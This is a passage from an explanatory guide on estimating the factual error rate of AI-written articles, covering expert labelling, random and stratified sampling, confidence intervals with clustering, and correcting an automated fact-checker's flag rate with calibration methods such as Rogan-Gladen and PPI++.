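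The specialists' 60.8% accuracy is weaker evidence about ordinary text than it seems, because the researchers had altered 120 of the 143 hidden claims in the finished test set. A specialist who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists judged 87 claims correctly. If those included all 23 supported claims, the specialists caught 64 of the 120 errors (53%); if those included none, they caught 87 (73%). This range assumes that the scoring considered only whether they correctly judged each claim as supported or unsupported. In the publisher's drafts, only about one claim in ten is wrong, so accuracy there would depend mostly on how reviewers treat correct claims.

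These were also difficult claims from research reports, and some take hours to check. A simple fact, such as the year a bridge opened, should be easier to check. Even so, the study is good evidence that a specialist's unaided verdict is a poor reference label for technical text.

The initial labelling took 65.5% of the experts' time. The three audit rounds together took the remaining 34.5%, because the experts had fewer disagreements to settle each time. Auditing only some of the disagreements lowered accuracy. In a simulation, accuracy after three rounds was 76.2% when a random quarter of the disagreements were audited and 89.5% when three quarters were.

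### Agreement is not proof

Evaluations often support their labels by reporting how often two people agreed. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance and equals 1 when two people always agree. In the study of difficult diagnoses, the raters had a kappa of 0.906 and settled 81 disputed cases by discussion. The high kappa shows they applied the rules consistently, but they could also have made the same mistakes, since even two raters who passed every claim without reading it would agree completely.

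If two labellers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss only 4%. If they miss the same errors, both miss 20%. Of the publisher's 2,000 wrong drafted claims, both would miss 80 in the first case and 400 in the second. Adding labellers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Jain and colleagues collected an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, and taking the majority verdict raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, which still left about a fifth of the sentences mislabelled.

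Annotators can also agree because one defers to the other. In a pilot, Huang's team found that second annotators from a slightly different specialty often went along with the first annotator, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

Published datasets have similar problems. On Factcheck-Bench, the team's automated checker disagreed with the official label on 36 of 200 claims. The team's own manual inspection suggested that 32 of those disagreements came from doubtful labels or ambiguous claims. One claim labeled false was "China's Olympic success has been remarkable since 1980s", although "remarkable" is a matter of opinion. The count of 32 may be too high, because the team had an interest in its checker looking good.

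### A working procedure

The publisher can't remove all of these errors, but it can make them easier to find and correct.

1. **Write the rules.** They should define a claim, each verdict and each level of severity, with examples. They should also list acceptable sources and give a date as of which claims must be true. In one older dataset that Huang's team rechecked, the label on a claim about the heart risks of ADHD drugs fitted a 2011 study, but a 2024 study with longer follow-up pointed the other way.

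2. **Run a pilot.** Two people label about 50 claims from articles outside the sample, compare their answers and rewrite any rule that they read differently. These labels don't count towards the result.

3. **Use two independent labellers.** Neither should have reviewed the articles for publication or see the other's verdicts. For each claim, they record a verdict, the source and the passage that supports it. Sessions should be short, because Huang's team saw attention fade over long ones. Hidden claims with known answers can show how many errors the labellers miss.

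4. **Send disagreements to a third person.** This adjudicator compares the evidence without knowing who supplied it, and records the reason for the decision. The adjudicator should also recheck a random share of the claims on which the labellers agreed, since otherwise nobody would look for the mistakes they share.

5. **Allow "undecidable" as a verdict, and report it separately.** Some claims stay unresolved even after careful work. When Huang's experts compared rival explanations for 17 disputed scientific claims, they could not settle 7.

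Undecidable claims turn the error rate into a range. If 8% of sampled claims are wrong and another 3% are undecidable, the sample's error rate is between 8% and 11%. The same 3% would be a bigger problem in the released text, where a measured error rate of 1% could really be as high as 4%.

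## Measuring the unreviewed text with a random sample

Once the publisher has written its rules for claims and errors, it can measure the pre-review error rate by checking a random sample of its drafts. A few hundred to a thousand claims usually give a useful estimate. The estimate can mislead people if they choose the claims badly or overestimate how much they can conclude from them.

### Drawing the sample

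Before anyone edits an article, the publisher saves an exact copy of what the model wrote. Otherwise, even a small fix, such as an editor correcting a date while pasting the text into the publishing system, would remove an error that belongs in the count.

The publisher then lists every draft, including any that editors later reject. If editors throw out the 20 worst drafts before the publisher makes the list, the measured error rate will be too low.

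A program picks articles from the list at random, and nobody may swap a chosen article for an easier one. An article about a forgotten canal might take a day to check, but it represents other articles on obscure subjects among the 500.

For each drawn article, someone lists every claim and the program draws from the list. If that is too much work, the person can divide the article into four parts, let the program draw one, and list every claim in that part. Listing only the claims that seem worth checking would make the sample no longer random. When articles differ in length, the program should draw the same share of claims from each. Drawing ten claims from every article would make a claim in a 20-claim article four times as likely to be chosen as one in an 80-claim article.

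Every part of an article needs a chance of being sampled, because errors may be unevenly spread. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) examined long summaries by four small or older models and found that errors were concentrated towards the end. Checking only opening paragraphs could therefore make the drafts seem more accurate than they are.

The labellers work from the saved drafts and do not see what the reviewers did. A labeller who knows that a reviewer let a date pass may be more likely to accept it, and the pre-review error rate would then leave out errors the reviewers missed. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took a similar precaution in *Kosmos*, where they tested an AI system that writes scientific reports. The scientists who judged its statements did not see the code or papers behind them, and had to reproduce each result or find support for it themselves.

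Because the drafts are saved, they can be labelled after publication. This labelling measures the accuracy of the drafts only, so the released text needs its own sample.

### Why convenient samples mislead

A random sample avoids the biases of checking only the first 100 articles, the most popular ones, or the passages that look suspicious, though these are easier to check. The first articles may come from an earlier version of the model's instructions, or from a list of subjects that began with the easy ones. Popular articles probably contain fewer errors than the rest, as do articles on the familiar subjects that editors prefer. Suspicious passages overstate the error rate, as user complaints do.

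In the earlier example of clustering, a fifth of the articles had an error rate of 24% and the rest had 4%, for an overall rate of 8%. If the 100 most popular articles all come from the more accurate group, checking them will give an error rate of about 4%, however careful the labellers are. Checking a larger number of popular articles would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure, because the interval accounts for chance in a random draw but not for bias in choosing the articles.

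### The estimate and its interval

Suppose the publisher draws 100 of its 500 articles at random and then 10 claims from each. The labellers settle all 1,000 claims and find that 80 are wrong, so the estimated pre-review error rate is 8.0%.

The most common formula for a 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of claims found wrong and *n* is the number of claims checked. It works poorly when the sample is small or errors are rare. With 2 wrong claims out of 100, it gives a range from −0.7% to 4.7%, even though an error rate cannot be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations of thousands of small model evaluations with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

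They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page from the American standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the Wilson formula, which amounts to:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) explains that the formula moves the middle of the interval towards 50%, as if the sample had about four more claims, half of them wrong. This shift is considerable in a small sample but becomes small as the sample grows. For 2 wrong claims out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 0.6% to 7.0%.

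For the publisher's 80 out of 1,000, the confidence interval runs from 6.5% to 9.8%, which just excludes the stated 10%. But the formula assumes that the 1,000 claims are independent, and they may not be, because they came in groups of ten. It also assumes that the labels are correct. If an imperfect judge supplies them, the publisher needs a correction such as the one in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026).

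### Errors cluster within articles

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested three AI tools on a journalist's questions about a set of documents. Of the 40 responses, 12 contained hallucinations, usually several each. The affected responses averaged four hallucinations for Gemini and three for NotebookLM. The sample is small and one author did all the labelling, but we would expect this pattern if some questions are harder than others.

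Errors might also cluster because one mistake leads the model to make more. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) tested this by making the first sentence of a biography false and letting the model continue. Accuracy in the second sentence fell by only 0.5%, and accuracy across all the sentences after the first was slightly higher than in the unaltered version. Difficult subjects are therefore a more likely cause of the clustering in the publisher's articles than one mistake leading to another.

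Whatever the cause, ten claims from one article tell the publisher less than ten claims from ten articles. If the first few claims about the canal are wrong, the next is more likely to be wrong too, and it adds little information about the other 499 articles. The design effect measures how much this widens the uncertainty:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of claims checked per article and *ρ* is the within-article correlation. The correlation is 0 if a claim's chance of being wrong doesn't depend on which article it is in, and 1 if every article is either entirely right or entirely wrong. In the example with error rates of 24% and 4%, it is about 0.09.

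If the correlation in the publisher's drafts is 0.1 and each article has 10 claims, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Dividing 1,000 by 1.9 gives an effective sample of about 526, so the 1,000 clustered claims are about as informative as 526 independent ones. Using 526 instead of 1,000 in the Wilson formula widens the interval to between 6.0% and 10.6%. This interval includes the publisher's 10%, so the sample does not rule that figure out, although the estimate suggests that the drafts may be somewhat better than that.

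Anglin tested this adjustment on simulated data with an average accuracy of 90% and a correlation of about 0.1, close to the publisher's situation. The data consisted of texts by different people, who correspond to the articles here. With 20 people and about 30 texts from each, a close relative of the Wilson interval contained the true value 93.0% of the time after the effective-sample adjustment. A further adjustment for the small number of people raised this to 94.7%. It multiplies the effective sample by (1.96/*t*)², where *t* is the corresponding value from Student's t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of people (or articles) minus one. With 100 articles, this reduces the effective sample only from 526 to about 514, but with five articles it would halve the effective sample.

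### Finding the correlation

The 0.1 is an assumption, and correlations in real data vary widely. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) measured how often a program's score for a sentence passed a cutoff in 946 documents. The correlation within documents was only 0.063 at one cutoff and 0.050 at another, but drawing whole documents instead of single sentences still reduced the effective sample by factors of 2.1 and 1.6, because the documents averaged 15 sentences. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) has about 45 questions for each rule about maintaining industrial equipment, and the correlation within a rule is about 0.9. Its thousands of questions are therefore worth about 130 independent ones, and the margin of error for a model that gets 75% right is 7.5 percentage points, instead of the 1.2 it would be if all the questions were independent.

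The publisher can measure the effect in its own sample. It calculates the error rate in each of the 100 articles, then divides the standard deviation of those rates by 10, the square root of the number of articles. The result is the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another. If the standard deviation is 11.8 points, the standard error is 1.18 points, as a correlation of 0.1 implies. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.86 points.

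When every article contributes the same number of claims, this is essentially the clustered standard error that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for questions that come in related groups. On three published tests, Miller found clustered standard errors that were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times the ordinary ones. The largest ratio, equivalent to a design effect of about nine, came from a reading test with many questions about each passage.

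Few published accuracy figures allow for the correlation between statements in the same report. Mitchener and colleagues report that 79.4% of the statements in Kosmos reports were accurate, based on 102 statements from three reports that they call representative. If the statements were independent, the Wilson interval would run from 71% to 86%. If the correlation were 0.1, with an average of 34 statements per report, the design effect would be 4.3, the effective sample would be 24 statements, and the interval would run from about 60% to 91%. Even that interval understates the uncertainty, because three reports are too few to show how much accuracy varies between reports, and the researchers apparently did not pick them at random.

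The publisher must also decide whether its figure describes the 500 articles it has or the articles the same model will write next. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* makes this distinction for benchmarks, where a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions is less uncertain than its accuracy on all similar questions. The publisher's sample includes a fifth of its articles, so the interval for these 500 is a little narrower, at about 6.1% to 10.4%. The interval from 6.0% to 10.6% applies to future articles only if the model, the instructions and the mix of subjects stay the same.

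### How many claims, and from how many articles

To plan a sample, the publisher guesses the error rate, *e*, and chooses a margin of error, *d*. If the claims are independent, the number it needs is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *e*(1 − *e*) / *d*²

The table gives rounded results for a 95% interval:

| Expected error rate | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points | Margin of a quarter of the error rate |
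|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 750 | 190 | 3,000 |
| 5% | 1,800 | 460 | 1,200 |
| 10% | 3,500 | 860 | 550 |
| 20% | 6,100 | 1,500 | 250 |

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many claims. The simple formula also slightly underestimates the number needed. For a 10% error rate and a margin of 2.5 percentage points, it gives 553 claims, whereas Anglin's table, which uses a more reliable type of confidence interval, gives 562.

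Many studies choose a margin of five percentage points and assume a rate of 50%, the rate that requires the largest sample. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) does this in a study of software faults and arrives at 384 files, before a small correction for the size of the collection. A five-point margin is of little use when the error rate is about 5%, because the range would run from 0% to 10%. McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, argue that the margin for a rare event should depend on how rare it is. The last column of the table follows that principle, which is why cleaner text needs a larger sample.

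The publisher needs to multiply all these sample sizes by the design effect. To estimate a 10% error rate to within a quarter of its value, it would need about 1,050 claims (550 × 1.9) from 105 articles.

With a correlation of 0.1, the choice of articles and claims makes a large difference:

| Articles | Claims from each | Total claims checked | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
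| 25 | 40 | 1,000 | 4.9 | 204 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.9 | 526 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.4 | 714 |
| 100 | 40 | 4,000 | 4.9 | 816 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.9 | 1,053 |

Checking every claim in 25 articles is the least informative way to check 1,000 claims. If the publisher has already checked 10 claims in each of 100 articles, checking 10 in each of another 100 improves the estimate more than checking all the remaining claims in the first 100, and takes a third as many extra labels. At this correlation, the effective sample size from 100 articles cannot exceed 1,000, however many claims the publisher checks in each.

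New articles have a cost of their own, though, because a labeller has to learn the subject and find sources before checking the first claim. A standard result in survey sampling balances the two costs:

best number of claims per article = √((cost of starting an article / cost of checking a claim) × (1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*)

If starting an article takes an hour and checking each claim takes six minutes, the best number of claims to check per article is about 9.5, so 10 is a sensible choice. If starting takes only 12 minutes, the best number is about four, and the publisher should sample more articles. It should check complete articles only if it also wants to know what share of them contain an error, or if the correlation between errors in the same article is close to zero, which makes extra claims from that article almost as informative as claims from new articles.

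### Sampling risky claims more heavily

A publisher may want to look more closely at some kinds of claim, such as numbers, quotations, citations and recent events. If these make up a fifth of the claims, a simple random sample of 1,000 will contain only about 200 of them. In stratified sampling, the publisher first sorts the claims into groups, called strata, and then samples each group separately. A program can do the sorting, and an occasional sorting mistake does not bias the result as long as the publisher counts each claim in the stratum it was drawn from.

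Suppose the publisher checks 500 claims from each of two strata:

| Stratum | Claims in the drafts | Claims checked | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky kinds | 4,000 | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| All others | 16,000 | 500 | 25 | 5% |

The risky claims are half of the sample but only a fifth of the drafts, so the publisher has to weight each error rate by the stratum's share of the drafts:

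0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8.0%

Someone who forgot the weights would divide the 125 errors by 1,000 and report 12.5%. That would imply 2,500 wrong claims in the drafts instead of 1,600, even though every label was correct. The same mistake is possible with the sample in Huang's study, which favoured important and doubtful claims, so its share of wrong claims is not the error rate of the reports.

Checking equal numbers of risky and other claims gives the publisher a better estimate for the risky claims, with a margin of 3.5 points instead of the 5.5 it would get from 200 of them. It doesn't improve the estimate of the overall error rate in this example. Ignoring clustering, the overall margin is 1.7 points, the same as for a simple random sample of 1,000. Matching the sample to the drafts, with 200 risky claims and 800 others, reduces the overall margin only to 1.6. Checking 900 risky claims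 and 100 others would double it to about 3.5, because those 100 would have to represent 80% of the claims in the drafts.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, reach a similar conclusion from experiments on existing human ratings of model responses. They grouped the responses by an automatic judge's score, and recommend starting with a sample from each group proportional to its size. Disproportionate samples did better on some datasets, but they could increase the error when the judge was confident about responses on which human verdicts varied. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that disproportionate sampling saves the most human work when a model predicts people's ratings well in some groups and badly in others. The publisher would need evidence of such a difference before relying on disproportionate sampling.

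It also needs evidence about which claims are risky. Citations are a good candidate, because people seldom notice when the details are invented. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts caught invented citation details only by chance, such as when one of them saw a mistake in their own name. But only a minority of the errors that Hagar and colleagues found involved invented names or numbers. The tools more often added unsupported descriptions of a source or presented somebody's opinion as a fact. Kosmos was also least accurate at interpretation. Of its statements that combined findings, 57.9% were accurate, compared with 85.5% of those from data analysis and 82.1% of those from the literature.

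The publisher should therefore consider a separate stratum for interpretive claims, such as why a bridge closed or what its designer intended. It should also keep checking a reasonable number of ordinary claims, in case its guess about which claims are risky is wrong. If nobody checks a stratum, the publisher cannot estimate its error rate by weighting the results from the others.

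## Using an automated checker without inheriting its mistakes

At the earlier rates of an hour per article and six minutes per claim, people need 200 hours to label 1,000 claims from 100 articles. An automated checker, usually a language model with web search, can check all 20,000 of the publisher's draft claims much faster. But it misses some errors and flags some correct claims, so the share of claims it flags is not the error rate. To estimate the error rate from that share, the publisher has to know how often the checker makes each kind of mistake.

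### From claim to verdict

A typical checker first extracts the claims from a text, such as "the bridge opened in 1932". It then searches for evidence on each claim, compares the claim with what it finds, and gives a verdict such as "supported", "contradicted" or "not enough evidence". SAFE, a well-known checker from 2024, judges claims using the snippets in Google's search results. According to *EAVer*, it can need 13 calls per claim: two to a language model to make the claim clear on its own and test its relevance, five to write search queries, five to Google, and one for the verdict.

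Newer checkers read more of the evidence. DeepFact-Eval, which Huang's team built for research reports, reads the whole report for context. It then summarises the documents it finds and checks each one for details the summary left out. If it still doesn't have enough evidence, it searches again.

The search for evidence is often the weakest step. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested nine systems, most built on older models, on four sets of claims. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points when they replaced the evidence the systems had found with evidence chosen by people. A checker can also make mistakes when it compares the claim with the evidence. *EAVer* gives the example of Einstein's Nobel Prize, which was the 1921 prize but was presented in 1922, so a page that mentions both years can mislead a checker.

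A claim may be true even if a checker finds no evidence for it. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) built a strict checker that traces numbers in AI-written papers back to the experiments behind them. People could trace 57% of the numbers it failed to verify in one sample and 72% in another.

The wording of the checker's instructions also affects which answers it flags. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared model judges with human labels on 900 answers. When the instructions asked about faithfulness, the judges often flagged answers that people had marked correct. Nearly all of the judges made this mistake less often when the instructions asked about factual correctness instead.

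### How accurate checkers are

Huang's team compared several checkers on 621 claims from research reports, using the expert labels from its audit rounds. Four older pipelines, including SAFE, were right on 52.5% to 58.5% of the claims. DeepFact-Eval was right on 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with the newer GPT-5. The table also includes GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that the team adapted for checking. The catch rates in the table are approximate, calculated from the published scores and the share of test claims that were unsupported (roughly 40%).

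| Checker | Accuracy | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | about 80% | 59.4% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | about 25% | 1.1% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | about 76% | 11.8% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | about 80% | 8.1% |

DeepFact-Eval catches no more errors than SAFE, but it flags far fewer correct claims, because SAFE often labels a claim unsupported when its search fails.

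Like a human reviewer, an automated checker can have high accuracy and still miss most errors. If the same catch and false alarm rates held for the publisher's drafts and 10% of the claims were wrong, GPT-Researcher would miss three quarters of the errors but still be right on about 91.5% of claims, compared with 90.7% for DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5.

DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 cost about $1.16 per claim, which would come to about $23,000 for the publisher's 20,000 claims. Checking ten related claims together reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

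A checker's performance depends heavily on the text it checks. SAFE's catch rate was about 80% on the research reports, but results that *EAVer* reported in late 2026 imply a rate of only 34% on FaStFact-Bench, a set of claims with human labels. On the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 58% without any search. The paper's own checker, a small model trained for the task, caught 64% and needed about three searches per text, compared with 107 for SAFE.

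Hobbs and Hinson, who sell the checker they tested, ran it on 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims it catches and the share of correct claims it leaves alone, was 79.5%, level with the best published result. But it caught 58% of unsupported claims in one dataset and 93% in another, and its false alarm rate ranged from 4% to about 40%. These tests also supplied the source text, whereas the checker would have to search for evidence when checking the publisher's articles. The publisher therefore has to measure the catch rate and false alarm rate on its own drafts instead of taking them from a published test.

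### Correcting the flag rate

A checker's flags, like the changes in a correction log, are a mixture of wrong and correct claims. The formula for the log therefore works here too, with the checker's false alarm rate, *f*, in place of the share of correct claims that reviewers alter:

*e* = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here *p* is the share of claims flagged and *s* is the checker's catch rate.

Suppose the publisher's checker has a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and flags 11.8% of the draft claims. The corrected error rate is (0.118 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 8.0%. The checker flags 2,360 claims, of which 1,440 are errors and 920 are correct. It misses another 160 errors. A publisher that reported the flag rate as its error rate would overstate the number of errors by almost half.

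False alarms take over as errors become rarer, because there are more correct claims to flag by mistake and fewer errors to catch. The same checker would give these results on 20,000 claims:

| True error rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Flag rate | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3,600 | 800 | 22.0% | 18% |
| 8% | 1,440 | 920 | 11.8% | 39% |
| 1% | 180 | 990 | 5.9% | 85% |

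Even when a checker misses very few errors, most of its flags can be false alarms if few claims are wrong. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini missed only 4 of 873 wrong answers but flagged 83 of 980 correct ones. Almost half the answers were wrong, so about nine in ten of its flags were right. If it checked 20,000 claims at the same rates and 1% were wrong, it would catch about 199 errors and raise about 1,680 false alarms.

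The correction therefore needs a precise false alarm rate. If *f* in the publisher's case were 6% instead of 5%, the corrected error rate would be 6.9% instead of 8.0%. The catch rate would have to be wrong by more than ten percentage points to have the same effect. If the true error rate were 1%, using 6% for *f* instead of 5% would give an estimate slightly below zero.

The formula also becomes unstable when *s* is close to *f*. If a checker flags wrong and correct claims equally often, its flag rate contains no information about the error rate, and the formula divides by zero. An error of one percentage point in the flag rate changes the estimate by 1.2 points when *s* − *f* is 0.85, and by five points when it is 0.2.

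Correcting for a checker's errors sometimes produces impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one dataset fell below zero because one of the judge's two accuracy rates was estimated from only three human labels. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) reports corrected accuracies above 100% in 30 of 35 cases, and in 28 of those the entire confidence interval was above 100%. The paper treats these results as evidence that the correction failed and keeps the raw figures. But the raw figures are still biased, so collecting more labels or using a better checker is a better remedy.

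### Measuring the checker's own mistakes

To estimate *s* and *f*, the publisher needs a calibration set: claims that have both a human reference label and a verdict from the checker. It can use the 1,000 randomly chosen claims that people have already labelled. If the checker flags 72 of the 80 wrong claims and 46 of the 920 correct ones, its catch rate is 90% and its false alarm rate is 5%.

Lee and colleagues use the same correction, which epidemiologists know as the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues treat "correct" as the positive, so their terms need translating:

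| Here | Lee and colleagues | Publisher's value |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, *e* | Accuracy, *θ* = 1 − *e* | 8% becomes 92% |
| Flag rate, *p* | Share judged correct, *p̂* = 1 − *p* | 11.8% becomes 88.2% |
| Catch rate, *s* | Specificity, *q*<sub>0</sub> = *s* | 90% stays 90% |
| False alarm rate, *f* | Sensitivity, *q*<sub>1</sub> = 1 − *f* | 5% becomes 95% |

Their version is *θ* = (*p̂* + *q*<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (*q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1), which also gives 0.782 / 0.85 = 92%.

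The confidence interval has to allow for uncertainty in *s* and *f* as well as in the flag rate. In the notation used here, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *e*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*<sub>w</sub> + (1 − *e*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*<sub>c</sub>) / (*s* − *f*)

where *n* is the number of claims the checker has judged, and *m*<sub>w</sub> and *m*<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of wrong and correct claims in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues also adjust the counts slightly, much as the Wilson interval does, to make the interval more reliable in small samples.

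For the publisher, their method gives an interval from 6.3% to 9.8% if we ignore clustering within articles. An ordinary interval around the raw flag rate would run from 11.4% to 12.2%, which would look much more precise but exclude the true error rate.

The human labels alone gave an interval from 6.5% to 9.8%, so the checker's 20,000 verdicts have not made the estimate more precise. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, which was estimated from 46 false alarms, and running the checker on more claims does not reduce it. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which the corrected estimate is more precise than one made directly from the same number of human labels. If 8% of claims are wrong, a checker that is equally accurate on wrong and correct claims would have to judge about 94% of each correctly to meet that condition, even with unlimited verdicts. If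 1% are wrong, it would need to judge about 99% correctly.

They also tested seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, the less capable GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### Dividing the calibration set

For a fixed number of labels, the best calibration set usually does not contain equal numbers of wrong and correct claims. Lee and colleagues' rule for a fairly accurate checker, translated into the terms used here, is

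wrong claims / correct claims ≈ *p*/(1 − *p*) × √((1 − *s*)/*f*)

They suggest a pilot with about ten claims of each kind to get rough values for *s* and *f*. For the publisher, the rule divides a sample of 1,000 claims into about 160 wrong and 840 correct, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. A simple random sample, with 80 wrong and 920 correct, does equally well. An equal split would widen the margin to about 2.1 points because it includes too few correct claims to measure the false alarm rate precisely.

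The publisher shouldn't favor flagged claims when choosing which ones to label, even to find more wrong claims, because this would distort its estimates of the checker's catch rate and false alarm rate. Suppose it labelled 500 flagged claims and 500 unflagged ones. About 305 of the flagged claims and 5 of the unflagged ones would be wrong, so the catch rate would appear to be 98% and the false alarm rate 28%. Putting those rates into the formula would give an error rate far below zero. The labels would still be useful if the publisher used stratified sampling, which weights each group by its share of all claims. Flagged claims make up 11.8% of the total and 61% of them are wrong, while unflagged claims make up 88.2% and 0.9% of them are wrong, which again gives an overall error rate of 8.0%.

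### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts with the error rate in the human-labelled sample and uses the checker to see whether that sample was unusual.

Suppose people find that 9.0% of the sampled claims are wrong, and the checker flags 13.0% of the sample but only 11.8% of all the drafts. The error rate is probably slightly higher in the sample than in the drafts as a whole. Basic PPI subtracts the full difference of 1.2 points from 9.0%, for an estimate of 7.8%. A refinement called PPI++ chooses how much of the difference to subtract, depending on how well the checker's verdicts match the human labels. For the publisher's checker, the best fraction to subtract is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 8.3%.

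Combining 1,000 human labels with the checker's verdicts on the other drafts in this way would give a margin of error of about 1.2 points, compared with 1.7 for the human labels alone. Reaching 1.2 points with only human labels would take almost 2,000 of them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more efficient than the Rogan-Gladen estimator, especially when the judge was poor.

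The gain depends on the checker. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared model scores with workers' ratings and found that adding the model's scores improved precision only slightly. PPI++ gives little weight to a useless checker, so with enough labels it should do no worse than human labels alone. But *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that PPI can do worse when there are very few labels. The software it describes requires at least 15 labels. That is far too few for a rare error, since 15 random claims from the publisher's drafts would contain about one error.

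PPI also needs human labels from the text it is measuring. Suppose the next 500 articles have an error rate of 4%, and the publisher reuses its old labels. If *s* and *f* have not changed, the checker would flag 8.4% of the new claims. The Rogan-Gladen estimator would correctly give 4.0%, but PPI++ with a weight of 0.6 would give about 6.0%. PPI++ is the better choice for a single set of drafts with its own random sample. Rogan-Gladen is attractive when the publisher wants to reuse a calibration set, but the checker may behave differently on new text.

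### Reusing a calibration set for another model

Suppose the publisher switches to a model that writes more vaguely, and the checker's false alarm rate rises from 5% to 8%. If the true error rate is still 8%, the checker will flag 14.6% of claims. With the old calibration, the formula will give an error rate of 11.2%, and the publisher will wrongly conclude that the new model makes more mistakes.

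Fiedler found a more extreme case with two small, older models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same calibration widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with *s* − *f* at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

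Fiedler recommends measuring *s* − *f* separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. Models that clearly differ should not share a calibration, but sharing can be unsafe even when no clear difference is found. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the intervals for the difference in *s* − *f* included zero. With Mistral Large as the judge, shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval for that gap excluded zero. The publisher should therefore label a fresh random sample whenever it changes the model that writes the articles. It should also recalibrate after changing the checker or its instructions, but then it can rerun the checker on claims that people have already labelled.

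### A checker tested on published papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used a GPT-5 checker to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in 2,500 published AI papers. One model looked for mistakes and a second tried to remove false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper.

To measure the checker's precision, the researchers reviewed all 316 of its flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. To estimate its catch rate, they took five of their own papers, made three copies of each and planted six errors in every copy, 90 in all. Over three runs, the checker caught an average of 60% of these errors, from 54% of wrong cross-references to 67% of mathematical errors.

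Nobody counted the correct statements in these papers, so the false alarm rate is unknown and the Rogan-Gladen formula can't be used. A rougher correction is

actual mistakes ≈ flags × precision / catch rate

This gives 4.7 × 0.832 / 0.60, or about 6.5 mistakes per paper. If the planted errors were independent, the 95% interval for the catch rate would run from about 50% to 70%, and that uncertainty alone would give a range of 5.6 to 7.8 mistakes per paper. The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. The 60 papers all had at least one flag for a potentially serious mistake, so the precision may be lower in an ordinary paper.

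Precision is even harder to reuse than a false alarm rate, because it changes with the error rate. The publisher's checker has a precision of 61% when 8% of claims are wrong but 15% when 1% are. The same problem affects comparisons over time. The number of flags per paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The precision and catch rate were calculated from pooled papers from different years, so part of that rise could reflect a change in how well the checker works on newer papers.

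## How well people find factual errors in model-written text

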